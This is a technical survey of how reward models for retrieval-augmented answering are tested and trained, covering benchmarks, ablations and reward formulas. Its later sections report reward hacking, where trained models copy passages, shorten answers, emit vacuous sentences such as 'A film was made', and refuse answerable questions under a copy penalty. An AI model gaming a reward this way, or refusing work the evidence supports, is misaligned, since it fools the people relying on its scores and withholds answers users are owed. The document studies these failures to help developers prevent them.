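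Adding the relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs raised the MRR from 9.4 to 25.0. Keyword search scored 18.4, which no earlier version of the reward model had beaten. The model did get better at judging relevance, but four of the seven pairs built from each question ranked one passage above another, so it had been trained on almost exactly this task.

The results on WebGPT's comparisons were much weaker. Rosset and colleagues tested on the 17,622 pairs that had a clear winner. Adding the relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs raised accuracy from 55.4% to 58.6%, while always choosing the longer answer would have scored 56.7%. The version trained before the corrupted answers were added to the training mixture had scored 57.6%, so most of the rise only made up for an earlier loss. OpenAssistant's reward model scored 76.5%, but its training data included WebGPT comparisons.

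The reward model was nearly perfect on ChatGPT's relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs, but this accuracy carried over poorly to WebGPT's human judgements of real answers with sources, where it scored 58.6%. That score doesn't mean the model failed to check the evidence, because WebGPT's overall ratings were noisy and reflected more than whether the sources supported the answer.

Agreement with people was higher on 500 difficult research questions, such as how sustainable technologies affect culture. At least three people judged each pair of answers. The reward model trained on the full mixture agreed with the majority 66.8% of the time. GPT-4 agreed 65.4% of the time and called a tie in another 8.9% of cases. A reward model trained only on votes agreed 38.3% of the time.

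However, this test doesn't strongly reward grounding. In 74.4% of comparisons, people preferred GPT-4's closed-book answers, written without evidence, to the answers it wrote after searching the web. The reward models trained on the evidence pairs matched this preference, ranking the closed-book answers first on average.

### Why the answer pairs can't take all the credit

It is tempting to subtract one row of the accuracy table from the next and credit the difference to the contrast between relevant and irrelevant passages. But at that step, three things changed together:

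- The training data gained pairs of answers written from relevant and irrelevant passages.
- MS MARCO questions entered the mixture for the first time. All the earlier pairs came from Stack Exchange.
- The mixture also gained six pairs per question that contained raw passages.

The second change alone could have made a large difference. MS MARCO questions are search queries, often short and clumsily worded, whereas Stack Exchange posts tend to be longer and more technical. The test pairs also came from MS MARCO. If the researchers sampled questions uniformly, as they describe, only about one training question in twenty came from MS MARCO, but even that small share may have helped the model with the test questions.

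The cumulative design is also a problem because each version includes all the earlier types of pair, so the effect of the new type may depend on what came before. The corrupted answers had lowered accuracy on open-book answers to 22.8%, and some of the later recovery may have come simply because they made up a smaller share of the training data.

To isolate the effect of the contrast in evidence, a developer could train several versions of the reward model on the same base mixture for the same number of steps. One version would add only the answer pairs, and another only the passage pairs. A third would add MS MARCO answers paired with answers to other questions, with no contrast in evidence. If the third version did as well as the first, the gain would come from the new questions and topic matching. Rosset and colleagues did not make this comparison.

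### Hiding and swapping the evidence

A developer can hide the evidence either by blanking out the passages when testing a finished reward model, as Rosset and colleagues did, or by training a second reward model on the same pairs without passages. The second model's accuracy shows how often the preferred answer can be identified from the question and answers alone. The two results may differ, because a model that always had passages during training may behave erratically without them.

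A small drop is hard to interpret without a set of pairs that need the evidence. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gives a parallel from a different task, in which language models judge whether requests and replies are safe. Adding context that explained the request had no significant effect on one dataset but consistently improved the judgements on another, whose prompts were novel. Testing on the first dataset alone would have suggested that the judges ignored context. Completely irrelevant context also barely affected most of the judges, which is reassuring only if the same judges respond to relevant context.

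Swapping the evidence gives a more specific result. The crossed bread example can serve as a test as well as training data. The developer calculates

$$S = [r(R, A) - r(O, A)] - [r(R, B) - r(O, B)]$$

where $r(R, A)$ is the score of Answer A with Passage R, and so on. Suppose that A scores 1.2 with R and 0.5 with O, while B scores −0.9 with R and −0.4 with O. Then $S$ is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. A reward model that ignores the passages always gets 0, however well it ranks the answers. So does one that simply adds a bonus for any passage about yeast.

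But a reward model can get a positive $S$ here just by checking whether the passage and the answer share a subject. The developer should therefore repeat the test with harder replacements, first a passage about warm kitchens and then a copy of R in which a sentence about kneading replaces the one about yeast. If the score of A falls when the passage about the price of bread replaces R, but not when the edited copy does, the reward model is matching topics.

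Abstention is worth testing in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues tested answering models on matched passages, they told every model to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "I don't know". A second model then sorted the replies into abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers. A reward model can be tested similarly by having it score both a correct answer and "I don't know" with each passage. The correct answer should score higher than "I don't know" if the passage is sufficient to answer the question, and lower otherwise. A reward model that relies on memory will fail on the insufficient passages, because it will still reward the answer for being true.

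### Controlling for length, style and the retriever

Before crediting a reward model with skill, a developer should test how well a trivial rule does. Always choosing the longer answer, for example, nearly matched the reward model on WebGPT's comparisons. It also helps to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. If the two groups were the same size and a model ranked 90% of one correctly but only 50% of the other, the overall accuracy of 70% would hide the difference.

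Style is harder to measure, but the developer can have a single language model rewrite both answers in each pair to a fixed length and format, then check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed any claims. If accuracy falls sharply on the rewritten pairs, the reward model was probably relying on style. The developer can also leave one answering model's output out of training and test on it, in case the reward model has learned to recognise particular models' writing.

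The retriever needs the same treatment because it determines what the off-topic passages look like. A keyword search may return a passage about bread *prices* rising, while a search by meaning is more likely to return general baking advice. Rosset and colleagues used one retriever, ANCE, to choose the passages for both training and test pairs, so their results can't show how the reward model would handle another retriever's mistakes. A developer could train on passages from one retriever and test on passages from another, with new questions in both cases.

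### RAG-RewardBench and RAG-Reward

Two projects from around the start of 2025 produced larger tests of reward models for retrieval-augmented generation. Both used commercial language models to judge which answers were better.

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on 1,485 pairs of answers. The questions come from 18 datasets, the passages from six retrievers, including Google Search, and the answers from 24 models. Besides general helpfulness and harmlessness, the pairs cover reasoning across several documents, precise citation, abstention and resistance to false documents. Four commercial models rated every answer, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They kept pairs whose scores differed by one to two points, to avoid very easy ones.

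The best of 45 reward models, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, ranked 78.3% of the pairs correctly. It reached 85.9% on general helpfulness but only 68.1% on citations, and the other models also tended to score lower on citations. Reward models that scored better on the reasoning pairs also tended to pick better answers. When seven reward models each chose from 32 candidate answers to questions that needed several documents, the correlation between their test scores and the improvement in the chosen answers averaged 0.80.

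The labels agreed well with human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.84 on a sample of 300 pairs. But they look less stable when the same four models that supplied the ratings are tested on choosing directly between the two answers. The models scored only 59.5% to 69.2%, so a model can evidently give quite different results when it rates an answer on detailed criteria than when it chooses between two answers.

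Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) built a test and trained a reward model in *RAG-Reward*. GPT-4o compared answers on unsupported content, completeness, brevity and, for questions with web sources, attribution. The answer that won on more criteria was preferred. An answer with an invented claim could therefore win by being more complete and shorter, although the researchers found that preferred answers were nearly always the ones judged to have less unsupported content.

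They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 35,000 of these pairs with the logistic loss. It ranked 83.8% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model they tested. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and test pairs, and people agreed with its labels on only 71% of a sample. Much of the new model's advantage may therefore come from learning GPT-4o's particular preferences.

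The researchers then trained two smaller answering models to imitate the best of 16 answers to each question, as scored by the reward model. GPT-4o preferred the trained Mistral model's answers to the original's 63.1% of the time, and the reward model did so 71.3% of the time. The two rates differed most on descriptions of restaurants written from structured data, at 54.4% and 66.4%. For that task, at least, some of the increase in reward didn't correspond to better answers as judged by GPT-4o.

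### ContextualJudgeBench

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced *ContextualJudgeBench*, which has 2,000 pairs of responses and a fixed order of priorities for judging them. The judge first considers whether a response should answer or abstain. If both responses answer, the more faithful one wins. Completeness decides between equally faithful answers, and conciseness between equally complete ones. This order settles cases that a general preference leaves open. For example, Answer A beats Answer D because D gives an unsupported rising time, and the judge considers faithfulness before how useful that detail would be.

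The eight parts of the test cover question answering and summarisation. Some pairs use existing human annotations, and in others a language model wrote or altered one answer. In one pair, both answers correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves as the winners of the 2015 NBA draft lottery, but the rejected answer adds a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers and the 2018 draft that the passage doesn't support. For some of the completeness pairs, the researchers removed some points from an answer and expanded others to keep its length about the same.

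Scores on this test aren't directly comparable between two kinds of judge, because random guessing gives them different scores. A reward model that scores each answer separately would get 50% by guessing. A language model that reads both answers together would get only 25%, because it has to pick the better answer in both orders. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original study, scored 55.3% by this stricter measure.

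Coman and colleagues trained their RAGferee reward models on 4,000 pairs of answers sorted by relevance, faithfulness and abstention, and then tested them. The table compares their largest model (24 billion parameters) with the best general-purpose reward model in their study (27 billion). Both models score each answer separately, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What decides the pair | General-purpose model | RAGferee |
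|---|---|---|
| Should answer, not abstain | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Should abstain, not answer | 23.2 | 81.6 |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2 | 75.6 |
| Completeness, question answering | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| Conciseness, question answering | 43.5 | 76.5 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6 | 57.0 |
| **Overall** | **59.7** | **75.2** |

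The overall improvement of 15.5 points is large, especially since the general-purpose reward models in the study were trained on 20,000 to 2.4 million pairs. Only about a fifth of the improvement comes from faithfulness. Nearly half comes from preferring abstention when the passage is insufficient, and another quarter comes from conciseness in question answering.

One general-purpose reward model preferred the proper abstention in only 8.0% of cases, far below chance. Ordinary preference data had apparently trained it to score an attempted answer above a refusal nearly always. In RAGferee, a few hundred training pairs with unanswerable questions were enough to reverse this preference.

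To test whether the passages mattered, Coman and colleagues trained the same models without them. The largest model's overall accuracy fell by about 18 points to 56.9%, about the level of general-purpose reward models. However, they also chose the pairs for this version without using the faithfulness labels, so the fall reflects both the missing passages and a different set of pairs.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, from September 2026, has the most recent results on the same test. Its best model overall was a version of Ministral-8B fine-tuned on legal pairs and pairs from *ContextualJudgeBench* itself. This result measures something different from RAGferee's, because the legal model was tested on the kind of pair it had trained on, while RAGferee was trained on MS MARCO and had to generalize to new sources and to summaries.

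The legal study found a bias towards short answers, whereas most of the general-purpose reward models in Coman and colleagues' study tended to favour long ones. The scoring method may explain part of this difference. For open-weight language models, the legal researchers used the probability the model assigned to each answer as that answer's score. Every extra word lowers the answer's probability, which puts long answers at a disadvantage unless the calculation corrects for length.

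### Reward models that improved when the passages disappeared

Coman and colleagues also tested their models on RAG-RewardBench, where the results were reversed. The general-purpose reward models scored 67.3% to 74.1%, and the RAGferee models scored 59.2% to 63.1%. The researchers then removed the passages from the test.

| Reward model | With passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 8 billion parameters | 71.6 | 67.1 |
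| General-purpose, 27 billion parameters | 74.1 | 70.0 |
| RAGferee, 7 billion parameters | 59.2 | 67.1 |
| RAGferee, 24 billion parameters | 61.5 | 67.9 |

The general-purpose models lost only about four points, and the RAGferee models improved. If the pairs had depended on the evidence, every model's accuracy should have fallen towards 50%. Coman and colleagues concluded that RAG-RewardBench mostly measures general preferences and that its passages are often irrelevant or unhelpful for judging the answers.

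The labels on pairs with false documents may be another reason. For those pairs, Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to write documents containing false information and labeled the answer that remained true as the better one. A reward model trained to prefer faithful answers could choose the answer that follows the false document. With the document removed, it could no longer be misled in this way. This affects only one part of the test, so it can't explain the whole reversal.

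The improvement shows that the passages influence RAGferee's scores, but not that the model checks an answer's claims against them. A model that only compared wording or subjects would also score differently without the passages. Coman and colleagues' main results do not include a test that keeps the answer the same and changes only one fact in the passage, which would distinguish between these explanations.

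## Using support for the evidence as a training reward, and how it is gamed

Rosset and colleagues did not use their reward model to train an answering model. The best evidence on what such training does therefore comes from studies that used related rewards, mostly the share of an answer's sentences that a checker marks as supported.

The closest Rosset and colleagues came was a research assistant built on Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model. The reward model ranked Vicuna's search queries and the passages it found, and guided it towards small revisions that raised its answer's score. People preferred the guided answers to Vicuna's closed-book answers 59.5% of the time. But at least one judge flagged irrelevant material in 39.1% of the guided answers, compared with 16.8% of the closed-book ones. This increase is surprising because the reward model was trained so heavily on relevance, but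 searching may have caused it. The rate rose similarly for GPT-4, from 6.0% to 23.6%, when it searched the web without a reward model.

### Selection, reinforcement learning and DPO

Of the three main ways a developer can use a reward, only best-of-n selection leaves the answering model unchanged. It improved WebGPT's answers more than reinforcement learning did.

Many developers now do reinforcement learning with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The answering model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and each one gets a reward. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

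$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage of answer $i$. Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model answers the dough question twice. One answer copies Passage R word for word. R supports both of its sentences, so it scores 1. The other is Answer D, which scores 0.5 because R doesn't mention the rising time. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the copy gets an advantage of +1 and Answer D gets −1. Training then makes all of Answer D less likely, including its accurate explanation of the yeast.

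Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the answering model on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Its derivation starts from a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, the KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and drift is a model that writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

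$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this equation can also run backwards, from the probabilities to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

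The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

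Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. An answer's score is, in effect, how much more likely training has made that answer, so the answering model serves as its own reward model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and found that it performed as well as or better than existing reinforcement learning methods, with almost no tuning. It left open what form reward hacking would take without an explicit reward. Later experiments suggest that models game rewards based on support by copying from the evidence.

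### Why copying raises the reward

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with up to nine billion parameters that wrote long answers from supplied passages. They prompted the models to answer in their own words, and the reward was the share of sentences that a support checker accepted.

The researchers called a sentence copied if at least half of its words fell within runs of five or more words that exactly matched the passages. They called all other sentences authored. They called a sentence vacuous if the checker accepted it when given the question but no passages. For example, "The song was released" would be vacuous in reply to a question about a song.

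Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, with $n_c$ copied and $n_a$ authored. If the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of the authored ones, the reward is

$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n}$$

Writing $c = n_c/n$ for the share of copied sentences gives

$$R = c\,s_c + (1-c)\,s_a = s_a + c\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If copied sentences pass the checker more often than sentences the model writes itself, the reward rises with the copied share $c$. Suppose the checker accepts 80% of the model's own sentences and 95% of copied ones. An answer with 40% of its sentences copied gets a reward of $0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.86$. Raising the copied share to 70% increases the reward to 0.905, even though the model's own sentences have become no more reliable.

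The checker rejects authored sentences more often than copied ones, and people also find more errors in them. Before any of this training, Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that need long answers. The checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers, human annotators marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

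A better checker therefore wouldn't solve the problem, which lies in what the reward measures. Copied sentences really are more faithful, so even a perfect checker would score them higher.

Selecting answers by score also favors copying. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight answers from the untrained models, the chosen answers contained more copied text than average for every model and dataset they tried.

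### Closing one shortcut opens another

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. Exact match is the percentage of known short answers that appear in the model's answers. The copied share here counts words, not sentences.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
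| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

With plain GRPO, the reward rose to 98.9% while the answers got much worse. After training, 81.0% of them contained no authored sentence. Copying alone can't explain so high a reward, because at the rates in the earlier samples, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would earn only about 95.8%. The model also cut its answers to about a fifth of their length, which presumably let it keep only the safest text.

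Llama-3.1-8B learned a stranger shortcut, writing sentences such as "A film was made." Its share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. The checker accepted nearly all of its sentences, for a reward of 99.8%, but exact match dropped from 35.2% to 0.5%.

The KL penalty limits drift from the original model but does not directly limit length. On Qwen3.5-9B, it held copying near its starting level, but the answers still became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. On the two Llama models, copying rose even with the penalty.

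A stronger penalty would probably not help much. Pham and colleagues argue this from the formula from which DPO is derived, in which a higher reward always makes an answer more likely, whatever earned the reward. At their penalty strength of $\beta = 0.04$, scoring 0.1 higher than another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. Raising $\beta$ shrinks that factor for both copied answers and better-written ones. They did not test a range of penalties.

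The copy penalty subtracted a small amount from the reward in proportion to the number of copied words. The researchers set its size so that, on average, a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. Qwen3.5-9B then refused to answer 64.5% of the ASQA questions. Across all four models and five datasets, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

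For DPO, the researchers paired answers from the original model and preferred the one with the larger share of supported sentences. Copying rose, but less than under plain GRPO. When they matched the pairs so that both answers had nearly the same level of copying and number of sentences, copying still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%.

The checker's preference for wording that resembles the passages may explain this. Among authored sentences, it accepted 91.4% of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 74.8% of the third that least resembled one. Matching pairs for exact copying doesn't remove that preference, so the trained model still moves towards the passages' wording. However, each trained model's row in the table comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

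### Authored-Sentence Credit

Plain GRPO's second weakness, shown in the example with Answer D, is that it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Pham and colleagues worked out which sentences GRPO would reinforce in the original models' answers, and found that it would reinforce copied sentences almost as often as well-grounded ones. Among sentences whose likelihood GRPO would have changed, it would have raised the likelihood of 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of the authored ones that had support and said something beyond the question, and even 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

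Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A copied or vacuous sentence gets nothing. Any other sentence gets a credit that depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

The credit is 0 when the checker assigns a probability of 0.5 or below, 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty, so a sentence rated just above 0.5 earns much less than one rated as certain.

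ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group, across every answer. In the two answers about dough, only Answer D's explanation of the yeast gets credit. The two sentences copied from Passage R and D's sentence about rising time get none. The yeast explanation therefore has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three sentences have −0.58 each, so training reinforces only the explanation. Under plain GRPO, its advantage was −1.

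The model also no longer gains reward by deleting the other sentences or declining to answer, because a refusal gets no reward if the checker labels it vacuous or unsupported.

The next table shows Qwen3.5-9B's average results over five datasets, three of which the researchers kept out of training. Gemma-4-31B, which they did not use in training, judged the errors. The "sentence reward" also scores sentences one at a time, but it doesn't check for copying or emptiness.

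| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

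The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, but only because the model writes hardly anything. ASC lowered the error rate and increased the number of supported sentences the model wrote itself, for all four models on all five datasets. The median error rate fell by 38%, and the median number of these sentences rose by 46%.

Both of ASC's extra tests seem to matter. Without the copy test, the share of words that Qwen3.5-9B copied rose to 33.3%, higher than before training. Without the test for vacuous sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

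Averaged over all the models and datasets, ASC's answers scored 90.6% on the original faithfulness reward, compared with 92.7% for GRPO with the KL penalty. A developer who chose between the two by that score would have picked GRPO, the worse method.

Two human annotators confirmed that ASC reduced errors, though by less than the automatic judge, Gemma, had indicated. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after. They found 33.2% of the earlier sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the later ones, a fall of about a quarter. The error rates measured with Gemma on the same model and dataset were 27.9% and 17.4%, a fall of 38%. These rates may be lower than the annotators' because the researchers counted a sentence as an error only if Gemma rejected it with near certainty.

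Readers may not notice much difference in the answers as a whole. Two language models compared complete answers and rated ASC's about equal to the original models', with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. People compared 75 pairs and preferred ASC's answer in 22, the original model's in 12 and neither in 41. The two language models preferred ASC's answers to those from each of the other trained methods, though only narrowly for the sentence reward.

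ASC has other limits. Its copy test only compares words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. The researchers found that ASC usually produced fewer near-copies than the original model, but a larger model or one trained for longer might still learn to paraphrase closely. They trained no model with more than nine billion parameters. ASC is also the wrong choice when users want exact quotations, as GopherCite's users did.

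The reward gives no credit for declining to answer, so models trained with ASC often answer when the passages are insufficient. On questions that the original model had rightly declined, the automatic judge usually preferred the refusal.

### Rewarding support and correctness together

Another way to discourage empty answers is to reward the model for being right as well. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this in two fields where unsupported answers can do serious harm. The model had to diagnose heart conditions from the records of intensive-care patients and answer multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, explaining each answer.

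The reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + 2\,r_{\text{support}}$$

- **Format** is 1 if software can read the answer and 0 if not. A medical answer must list exactly five diagnoses, each with some reasoning.
- **Correctness** in medicine is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match a recorded one. In law, it is 1 for the right letter and 0 otherwise.
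- **Support** comes from an entailment model, which estimates how likely the evidence is to entail the reasoning and how likely it is to contradict it. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Putting a whole patient record into the entailment model could exceed its input limit and obscure the relevant finding. Tamo and colleagues therefore combined the patient's main complaint and recent history with one other section at a time, such as the physical examination or the imaging report. They kept the strongest result, whether support or contradiction, so a diagnosis can score well even if only one section of the record supports it.

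With these weights, a wrong answer with well-supported reasoning can score as high as a correct answer, or higher. Evidence that neither supports nor contradicts the reasoning gives a support score of 0.5, so a well-formatted bar exam answer with the right letter and such reasoning earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points. A well-formatted answer with the wrong letter and fully supported reasoning also earns 3 points (1 + 0 + 2). If the evidence contradicts the reasoning behind a correct answer, the total is only 2. An answer must be both correct and fully supported to earn the maximum of 4.

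Training with GRPO on this reward improved both qualities, but by very different amounts. The table shows medical results. F1 measures how well the top three diagnoses match the recorded ones, and the support score runs from −100 to 100.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 54.5 | 47.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 53.9 | 21.3 | 61.1 |
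| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 | 46.8 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 | 49.3 | 23.5 | 40.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 48.4 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and clearly supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 11.6% to 2.4%.

On the bar exam, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error for such a small test. But the share of its correct answers that were clearly supported by the supplied law doubled, from 32.8% to 67.6%.

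Most of the gain in medical accuracy came from the correctness reward. When Tamo and colleagues trained without the support reward, F1 reached 57.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and 54.2 for Gemma-3-12B. Adding the support reward lowered these figures to 54.5 and 49.3. For Gemma, the drop was more than half of the improvement in F1, though Tamo and colleagues describe it as small. With the support reward, the average support score across the sections of the record rose from 56.4 to 77.0 for Llama and from 25.8 to 38.0 for Gemma.

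EvidenceRL also reports results for DPO on support alone. Eight models answered each training case, and the best-supported answer was preferred over the worst-supported one. For Llama-3.2-3B, this raised support to 63.6 but left F1 at 38.7, far below EvidenceRL's 54.5. For Gemma-3-4B, DPO reached a support score of 70.8 and an F1 of 46.3, compared with 56.0 and 46.8 for EvidenceRL. So rewarding correctness didn't always give a better balance between support and F1. The comparison isn't clean, because the DPO pairs also let small models imitate answers from larger ones.

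Some of the measured improvement may be specific to the entailment model used in training. When a different entailment model judged support, the share of diagnoses that were correct and supported still rose for all five models, but by only 1 to 16 points. The gain is therefore probably real but smaller than the main figures suggest. Tamo and colleagues think the second entailment model gave lower scores because it had no biomedical training.

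EvidenceRL's reward should prevent some of the shortcuts that Pham and colleagues found. A sentence like "A film was made" contains no diagnosis, and the format check rejects answers with fewer than five diagnoses. A model could still game the reward by copying, because a diagnosis followed by sentences from the patient's record would probably get a high support score. Tamo and colleagues don't report how much text their models copied. Unlike ASC, their method also needs a known correct answer for every training question.

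### Which shortcuts a reward model trained on off-topic passages might share

Copying the passage is the most likely way for a model to game this reward. Rosset and colleagues treated raw relevant passages as good answers in their training pairs, and they describe no pair in which a written answer beats one. The reward model therefore can't learn from these pairs that explaining Passage R is better than reciting it. It might learn this from other parts of the training mixture, which favour answers written by people and by ChatGPT. The reward model is public, so a developer could check by using it to score relevant passages against good answers written from them.

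To prevent copying, the training data would need pairs in which a well-supported explanation is preferred to a block of copied text. Adding harder pairs that test support would not be enough, because near-miss passages and corrupted claims train the reward model to detect missing support, and a copied sentence is supported.

Shortening seems less likely with Rosset and colleagues' reward model. The faithfulness reward is an average over sentences, so deleting a doubtful sentence raises it. Their reward model gives the whole answer one learned score, and it was trained on preferred answers that tended to be thorough, detailed and in ChatGPT's style. An answering model trained on these scores might well start writing long, polished answers full of specifics. The rising time in Answer D would then raise its score.

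The reward for vacuous sentences is harder to predict. A reward model that matches topics may favor "Dough rises during baking because something in it makes it rise" because it stays on the subject. But the sentence lacks the detail of the answers that the model learned to prefer.

When GRPO uses a single score for the whole answer, it also reinforces every sentence in an answer the reward model prefers, including any the evidence doesn't support. ASC was designed to fix this problem. Scoring each sentence separately might not work with this reward model, because it was trained on complete answers and passages.

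A developer could skip the reward model and use the pairs for DPO, but DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. Answers A and B came from different passages, so the developer would have to choose which passage to put in the prompt. If the prompt contains Passage R, the pair trains the model not to write about the price of bread, which it would hardly ever do after reading about yeast. The pair would make Answer A more likely, but it would do little to discourage the errors the model makes.

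Rosset and colleagues' experiments don't test these predictions. Anyone who trains an answering model this way should track copied text, length, empty sentences and refusals from the start, and measure support with a checker that wasn't used in training. In Pham and colleagues' run with plain GRPO, the answers became shorter within the first quarter of training, and no one could have detected the problem from the reward alone.

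## Deciding what to prefer when the evidence is missing, false or conflicting

Pham and colleagues' copy penalty led models to refuse questions that the passages could answer, while their remedy led models to answer when the passages were insufficient. Even with a better support checker, developers would still have to decide which answer should score higher when no passage helps, a passage is false, or passages disagree, and the reward model learns whatever they decide.

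### When no passage answers the question

Suppose a user asks why dough rises, and the answering model receives only Passage O, which is about the price of bread. If the user wants to know what the documents support, the best reply is to abstain, for example by saying "The passage covers bread prices and does not explain why dough rises."

That reply would be the rejected one in Rosset and colleagues' pairs. The label is correct if the reward model's input contains Passage R, because the abstention is then needless. If the input contains Passage O or no passage, the label is a mistake, because it teaches the reward model to score abstentions low in general.

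Developers can counter this by explicitly rewarding proper abstentions. Sim and colleagues' Ground-GRPO method adds a refusal reward to the points it gives for correct and properly cited statements. A reply counts as a refusal if software scores its similarity to a fixed sentence of apology above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the points for a reply with one statement, excluding points for correct formatting.

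| | Reply is a refusal | Reply attempts an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages are sufficient** | 0 | 0.5, plus up to 1 for a correct statement with a sound citation |
| **Passages are insufficient** | 0.85 to 1 | 0 |

These points determine how sure a model should be that the passages are sufficient before it answers. Let $p$ be the probability that they are. Refusing earns about $1 - p$ on average. If the model would get both the answer and the citation right, answering earns $1.5p$, so it maximises its expected reward by answering when $p$ is above 0.4. If it would get the answer wrong, answering earns only $0.5p$, and the threshold rises to two-thirds. Doubling the reward for refusing would make the model more cautious, raising the first threshold to 0.57.

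The software checks for one fixed sentence, so it would probably give the abstention about bread prices no credit, the same as an invented answer. But the abstention gives the user more information than a stock apology does.

The first training stage used 300 questions that the passages could answer, so the model learned to answer and cite. The second used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and added the refusal reward. The next table shows results for two 8-billion-parameter models that reason before answering, tested on ExpertQA, which neither stage used. The refusal score, out of 100, measures how well a model separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

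| Training | Qwen3 answered | Qwen3 refusal score | Llama-3.1 answered | Llama-3.1 refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 43.7 | 98.0% | 26.6 |
| First stage only | 99.4% | 25.9 | 98.5% | 26.0 |
| Second stage only | 80.8% | 45.6 | 97.7% | 27.0 |
| Both stages | 52.7% | 60.9 | 45.5% | 63.8 |

The two stages improved refusals a lot together, but not much separately. Both models still answered too often. A model that answered every question scored 23.9, which implies that the passages were sufficient for only about 31% of the questions.

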